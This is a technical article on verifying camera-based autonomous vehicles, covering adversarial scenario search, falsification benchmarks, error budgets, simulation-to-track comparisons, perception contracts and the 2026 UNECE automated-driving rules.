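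The tested driving agent received a map-like view from above instead of camera images. Hanselmann and colleagues also applied KING to TransFuser, an agent that uses CARLA's camera and lidar, which are not differentiable. Using KING, they caused collisions in at least 80% of the scenarios with four other cars, but they published no black-box comparison for TransFuser.

The shortcut works because a collision depends on the cars' positions. It wouldn't help find the shadow problem in TaxiNet, because the time of day affects the outcome only through the rendered image. When the search ignores the renderer, the derivative of the outcome with respect to the time of day is zero.

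A rule-based expert driver with full information couldn't avoid the collision in about 20% of KING's scenarios. Hanselmann and colleagues discarded such cases and trained the map-based agent further on the rest, mixed with regular driving data. The agent's collision rate on new KING scenarios fell from 100% to 28.6%, compared with 57.1% after further training on regular data alone. On handcrafted intersection scenarios, it fell from 17.5% to 8.1%.

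### When derivatives mislead

If a renderer gives each pixel the colour of the surface at its centre, a black pixel's value jumps from 0 to 1 as a white bumper slides across it. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so it doesn't show that moving the bumper affects the pixel. If the renderer instead averages the colour over the whole pixel, the value rises steadily and the derivative is 1 per pixel width. Dawson and colleagues reduce the problem by blurring the scene and using shapes with smooth edges, although the search then runs on slightly different pictures.

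Contacts cause similar jumps in the dynamics. When a wheel narrowly misses a kerb, the derivative describes only free rolling, not the impact a centimetre further on. Dawson and Fan prove that their sampler converges quickly if the cost is smooth, but acknowledge that rigid contact violates this condition.

Discrete choices, such as TaxiNet's six cloud types, have no derivative, so a search has to try each one or choose among them at random.

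Because the robustness value ρ is a minimum over time, its derivative depends only on the worst moment of the run. The derivative can therefore also jump when a small change in the scene makes a different moment the worst one.

### Searches that need no derivatives

Most simulators provide no derivatives, so black-box methods remain widely used. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of the 2025 falsification competition, in which each tool made ten attempts per requirement, each with up to 1,500 simulations. The strongest tool, FReaK, uses methods from verification to search for failures. It learns a simplified model of the system from its simulations, computes that model's reachable sets, and uses a mixed-integer solver to pick the next input.

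Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, to propose each input. The prompt includes the requirement, the names of the inputs, the recent scores and the moment that determined each score. The language model matched or beat the best competition tool on 14 of 21 requirements. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations they needed in brackets.

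| Requirement | FReaK | Language model | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed at most 120 for the first 20 s | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| AT51: a rule about gear changes | 10 (8.7) | 0 | 1 (923) |
| NN: a neural network controller | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) | 10 (38.6) |
| NNβ: a variant of NN | 10 (30.9) | 0 | 0 |

The language model broke AT1 on the first simulation every time. The names "throttle" and "brake" are enough to suggest full throttle and no braking, but a numerical optimiser does not use the names. The advantage disappears when the names give no clue to the failure, as in the other three rows. The language model had only 100 simulations per attempt, so its success rates might rise with more. None of the systems in these tests used a camera.

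In driving, it is often hard to find a failure worth fixing. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) identifies the central challenge as generating scenarios that are both dangerous and plausible. DiffScene, a method described in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), starts from a diffusion model of ordinary traffic and steers its output towards dangerous scenarios while enforcing traffic rules and physical limits. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) demonstrates that reinforcement learning can train a generator of starting scenes even when the danger score has no derivative.

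Zeng and colleagues search for attacks that the tested car can avoid. If an optimiser adjusts the attacking car and the tested car together, the tested car's safety requirement also pushes the attacker away, which can cancel the attack. Their method therefore adjusts the attacker first, while the tested car keeps to its original path. It then fixes the attacker's path and looks for a safe response. Both steps use derivatives of a simple motion model, as KING does, and the method uses the formal requirement to decide whether to accept the scenario. The share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than with a conventional objective tuned for each scenario type. The method works with the cars' paths, so it doesn't search for failures caused by the camera image.

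### A search that finds nothing

If n independent random scenes all pass, the formula from the ScenicProver example gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the distribution that generated the scenes. Random sampling found no violation of AT1 in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each, so with 99% confidence, at most 0.031% of inputs chosen this way break the requirement. Yet holding the throttle fully open breaks it every time. A driver can do this by flooring the pedal, but random sampling almost never produced anything close to it because it chose seven throttle settings and three brake settings independently.

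A guided search doesn't support even that statement, because it chooses each scene based on earlier results. The language model found no violation of AT51 in 1,000 simulations, while FReaK needed fewer than nine on average to find one. To bound the failure rate after an unsuccessful search, an engineer has to test fresh random scenes, as Dawson and Fan did. If 100,000 of them pass without a failure, the failure rate is at most 0.0046% with 99% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million at the same confidence takes about 4.6 million passes.

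Importance sampling can combine a guided search with statistical estimation by correcting for the scenes that the search favours. If it draws dusk scenes ten times as often as the scene description does, each failure at dusk counts as a tenth of a failure. Dawson and colleagues note that the method works poorly with many parameters, because failures become too sparse to sample.

None of these methods rules out failures between the tested scenes. Ruling them out would require a guaranteed limit on the rate of change, as in the half-metre test example in the first section. Here the limit would be on ρ's rate of change, and the derivatives that a search computes don't provide it.

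## Check whether the result holds outside the simulator

Proofs and searches both end in a statement about the simulator. On a real road, four differences can make that statement wrong:

- The real scene may not belong to S. A description that lists only parked cars as obstacles leaves out a rider who has fallen off a scooter.
- The camera's picture may differ from the one that g renders, for instance because of dirt on the lens.
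- The car may not move as F predicts, because its brakes are worn or the road slopes.
- The software may differ from the functions in the proof. O'Kelly and colleagues, for example, replaced a path planner with a network that imitates it, and a real computer needs time to process each picture.

An engineer can express errors in images, motion and timing as distances and add them up. But a scene outside S has no simulated counterpart, so no safety margin accounts for it.

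### An error budget for the braking car

Take a real picture x of a scene with parameters s, in which the true distance is d. Suppose a verifier has proved that the estimate is within ε of the truth on every simulated picture. Suppose also that replacing the simulated picture with the real one changes the estimate by at most η. Then

|p(x) − d| ≤ |p(x) − p(g(s))| + |p(g(s)) − d| ≤ η + ε.

The budget compares the network's estimates because a real and a rendered picture of the same road differ slightly in almost every pixel. Those differences would exceed any pixel-noise budget like the one for the slow-vehicle sign. If the proof uses a camera surrogate, η also has to cover the surrogate's errors. The published fidelity scores don't give a value for η because they compare pictures, not the network's estimates.

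The earlier braking calculation had ε = 5 m and a car at 10 m/s that brakes fully once the estimate falls below 12 m. That left less than 20 cm to spare. With η = 2 m, an estimate of 12 m could mean a true distance of 5 m, and the car needs 6.3 m to stop. The threshold T has to satisfy

T ≥ ε + η + v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, a the deceleration, and t the time from one picture to the next plus any delay before the brakes act.

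| What the budget includes | ε | η | v·t | Stopping distance | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 5 m | 0 | 0.5 m | 6.3 m | 11.8 m |
| Real pictures | 5 m | 2 m | 0.5 m | 6.3 m | 13.8 m |
| Also brakes 10% weaker | 5 m | 2 m | 0.5 m | 7.0 m | 14.5 m |
| Also a delay of 0.1 s | 5 m | 2 m | 1.5 m | 7.0 m | 15.5 m |

With the larger threshold, the car may start braking as far as 22.5 m from the obstacle, compared with 17 m before.

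A verifier can prove ε, but η has to come from measurements because it depends on the real camera, which no formula describes. An engineer could drive the car along surveyed routes, render the same scenes and compare the estimates from the real and rendered pictures. Searching for photographs that match a Scenic program finds the right type of scene, but this comparison needs the same scene. If the difference stays under 2 m throughout 459 randomly chosen approaches, then with 99% confidence it exceeds 2 m in at most 1% of approaches chosen the same way. The test has to count approaches rather than pictures because the car takes 120 pictures while covering 60 m at 10 m/s, so a limit that fails for 1% of pictures could fail in almost every approach.

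With a measured η, the total is statistical too, and the engineer could have measured the network's error directly on the 459 approaches, without a renderer or a proof. The budget is more useful for scenes too dangerous or too rare to stage. The proof covers those scenes, but the engineer has to assume that the η from ordinary scenes still applies. This assumption is plausible for an unusual obstacle position in daylight, but doubtful for glare from a low sun if the measurements didn't include any.

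### From simulation to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the best direct comparison of simulated and real tests. Fremont and colleagues built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and tested a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. The three varying parameters are when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A run is unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 m of each other (the front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre).

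About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track with a pedestrian dummy. The "marginal" cases were safe in simulation, but their parameters were close to those of failures.

| Case | Verdict in simulation | Closest distance, simulation | Closest distance, track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
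| F2 | Unsafe | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | Safe, marginal | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | Safe, marginal | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | Safe, marginal | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | Safe | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | Safe | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Outside the simulator, its unsafe verdict held in 5 of 8 runs, one of which ended in a collision, and its safe verdict held in 14 of 15. If the verdicts were unrelated to the real outcomes, a split at least this favourable would occur less than 1% of the time. But 15 runs are too few to support a safety claim. If the runs are independent, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% in scenes that the simulator calls safe (at 95% confidence). A large simulated margin didn't ensure safety either, since case M3 had the second-largest margin and still produced a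 near miss.

Some of the mismatch came from the test equipment. The hardware couldn't start the dummy automatically, so a person triggered it when a countdown ended. GPS errors could shift the car's starting position, and the simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one. To remove the timing error, the researchers measured what the dummy did in four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't capture the effect of a slight uphill slope.

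The researchers measured the remaining gap between simulation and reality with the Skorokhod metric, a worst-case distance between two timed paths that counts a deviation of one metre or a delay of one second as 1. Proven limits on this distance would let a guarantee carry over from simulation to reality. The average distances for the four runs were between 5 and 11, while the largest simulated margin in the seven cases was 3.45 m. The researchers conclude that their simulator isn't yet accurate enough to yield guarantees about the real car.

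Repeated simulations of the same case also differed, by 1.1 to 3.7 on the same metric. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. A proof that treats the software as a fixed function from images to commands does not account for this variation.

The replays suggest that four of the six unsafe runs resulted from bad planning, in which the car switched between yielding and overtaking. Another came from a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and the last from a failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A proof about perception would therefore have addressed only one of the six, although that one was the collision. Apollo detected obstacles with lidar in these tests, so the study provides no estimate of η for a camera. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs,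 so collecting 459 runs this way would take more than 18 days.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract replaces a model of the images with a set M(s) of estimates that the network may return in each state s. The closed loop is safe if the network's estimate always lies in M(s) and every estimate in M(s) leads to a safe next state.

For the braking car, the contract can be very short. At 10 m/s, the car moves half a metre between pictures and needs 6.3 m to stop. While it is more than 6.8 m away, it can safely wait for the next picture, so any estimate is acceptable. It takes one picture between 6.3 and 6.8 m, and the estimate from that picture must be below 12 m. This requirement is much weaker than a 5 m tolerance at every distance, and an engineer can test it with one picture per approach.

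In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues automated this kind of reasoning for a lane-keeping car. They divided the car's offset and heading into cells, collected at least 300 simulated images per cell and fitted a linear formula for the network's typical estimate, including any bias. They then used an optimiser to find the largest radius around that estimate within which no value could violate the requirement. Finally, they checked the result against code for the controller and the dynamics using CBMC, a tool that proves properties of C programs.

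The safety requirement determines the radius, so the set can be too small to contain the actual network's estimates. The researchers counted how many of the estimates fell inside it. With 160 cells, the share exceeded 90% in several cells. It was close to zero in a band of states where the car is already almost on course, because the researchers required the tracking error never to increase, and a car with almost no error cannot tolerate a wrong estimate. They consider the well-centred states in this band unproblematic. A robot that follows rows of corn showed the same pattern.

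Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the match as a probability of safety, because they sampled states and conditions uniformly, and these don't occur uniformly in real driving. Even in a cell with a 90% match, one estimate in ten falls outside what the proof covers.

A related method can include perception errors in a reachable set. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) used the reachability tool Verse to compute such a set for an air taxi that locates its landing pad by camera. The set avoided the obstacles, so the landing is safe if the actual detection errors stay within the modelled ones.

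### Checking the contract in a new place

A contract that holds in one place may fail in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* replaces the fixed set of estimates with measured probabilities. For each cell of states, it counts how often each size of error occurs and computes a confidence interval for that frequency. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of a safe run consistent with all the intervals. The result is a guarantee, with confidence 1 − α in the data, that a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

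When the system moves to a new environment, the engineer collects new data there and calculates the probability that each cell's new error rate lies within its old interval. If this probability is low, the old guarantee no longer applies. To get one figure for the whole system, the paper recommends the median over all cells, because cells with little data would otherwise dominate. But the median can be high even when almost half of the cells have changed, so it is useful as a warning but does not guarantee that the old intervals still hold. Using the lowest probability over all cells is more cautious.

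The model also samples the environment's random effects independently at each step. Suppose fog hides the obstacle on one day in ten, so the network misses it in 10% of pictures. A model with independent errors gives a 0.1% chance of three misses in a row. The actual chance is about 10%, because fog that hides the obstacle in one picture also hides it in the next.

### Correcting the estimate while driving

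During a drive, the car has the network's estimate but not the true state, so it can't look up M(s). It needs the reverse contract, which gives the set of states that could have produced the estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trained such a contract and used it for control.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) add a rule that the system acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. If the network estimates a distance of 30 m in fog and the true distance could be between 22 and 33 m, the car acts as if it were 22 m. They learned the sets from 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, using a network with random weights that gives a range of answers when queried repeatedly.

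The method was tested in the CARLA simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle, with three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With the actual networks, only the nine combinations in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and runs took 2.8% longer on average.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe if the true state always lies in the computed set. On test data, the true state was in the set 91.2% of the time, and they trace all 12 remaining failures to moments when it was outside. Nine of those failures involved one controller and none involved another, so the choice of controller also mattered.

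The proof also requires any action that is safe in one state to be safe in every less risky state. This makes sense for braking, because a car that brakes early enough for an obstacle at 22 m also stops before one at 33 m. It can fail for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane has to steer right, and the same command could take a car near the right edge out of the lane. If the set includes both positions, choosing the riskier one may be wrong.

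### Calibrated bounds for a camera that shifts

Some robots use a visuomotor policy, a network that turns camera images directly into movement commands. The network produces no distance estimate to put in a contract, so a bound has to apply to the commands. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the commands can change if the camera has rotated by up to 1° and shifted by up to 1 mm along each axis since it was installed.

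The method, called split conformal calibration, draws one random camera position for each of 200 starting situations in simulation and records the largest change in any movement command over 16 moments of the task. It then takes the second largest of the 200 results as a limit. For a new situation and a new camera position drawn the same way, the change stays within that limit with a probability of at least 99%.

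For a task in which a robot arm puts a bowl in a drawer, the median limit over three training runs was 0.191 in the robot's command units. Training that penalises wide output ranges cut it to 0.111. This method leaves the large image-processing part of the network unchanged, compresses its output to 32 numbers, and propagates a box around those numbers through the small remaining part to get the output ranges. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the worst point it can find in the box, cut the limit to 0.138.

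The 99% is an average over starting situations and camera positions, so it doesn't apply to each individual camera. With uniform sampling, a position in the outer fifth of the range for all six coordinates comes up about six times in 100,000 draws, but a camera knocked into such a position stays there. The limit also applies to commands, not collisions, so a safety proof would still have to carry the error through the dynamics.

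Huang and colleagues note that an end-to-end guarantee would need a proven link from camera positions to the 32 numbers. Interval images could bound the pictures, but the bounds become too loose as they pass through a large image network.

### Is a tested assumption good enough?

Each of these results combines a proof or theorem with a measurement.

| Result | Proved | Measured | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
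| Error budget | Error of at most ε on simulated pictures | η | η also holds in untested scenes |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Safety for every estimate in the set | Share of estimates in the set | The network stays within the set |
| *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* | Lowest probability of a safe run | Error rates, with confidence 1 − α | Errors are independent from step to step |
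| Miao and colleagues | Safety if the true state is in the set | 91.2% of test data meet this condition | Actions for riskier states suit safer ones |
| Huang and colleagues | 99% coverage for new samples | The limit on command changes | New situations and camera positions follow the same distribution |

Critics object that testing an abstraction does not prove it correct. Hsieh accepts this and calls his own sampling-based check a compromise. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds that vision networks are fragile when their environment changes.

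A modelled camera is also an assumption, so a proof about the model g applies to a real car only to the extent that the car's camera behaves like g. Hsieh and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to prove anything about a real sensor while many of the factors that affect it are unknown.

Both sides are right, so the choice between them depends in practice on which assumption an engineer can check. A contract is much easier to test than a claim about whole pictures because it concerns only one or two numbers per picture. But tests cover only the sampled states, while a proof about g also covers the states between them for the simulated part of the error. An engineer can also combine the two approaches, because the error budget is itself a contract in which M(s) contains every estimate within ε + η of the true distance.

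### What the rules require of simulators

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Their test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must keep monitoring it after release.

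The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. The register GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists one version as UN Regulation No. 185. The other is a global technical regulation, which requires a comprehensive safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A UNECE official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, while WAM reported that this would take about a month.

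A separate guidance document partly covers how a manufacturer should show that a simulator is credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists simulation credibility frameworks among its topics. The text was still a draft after a workshop in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) announced a revision for a September session. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

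In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with its first guidance for "Level 1" machine learning applications. Hsieh and colleagues cite it as an example of regulators' early work on the subject.

A proof about g could support the safety case that the UNECE rules require, but it wouldn't replace the track tests or real-world trials. It would also need the same credibility evidence as a simulated test, because an error in the renderer affects both. Measurements of η would be useful evidence for either, since they show how much the simulator's errors affect the network under test.
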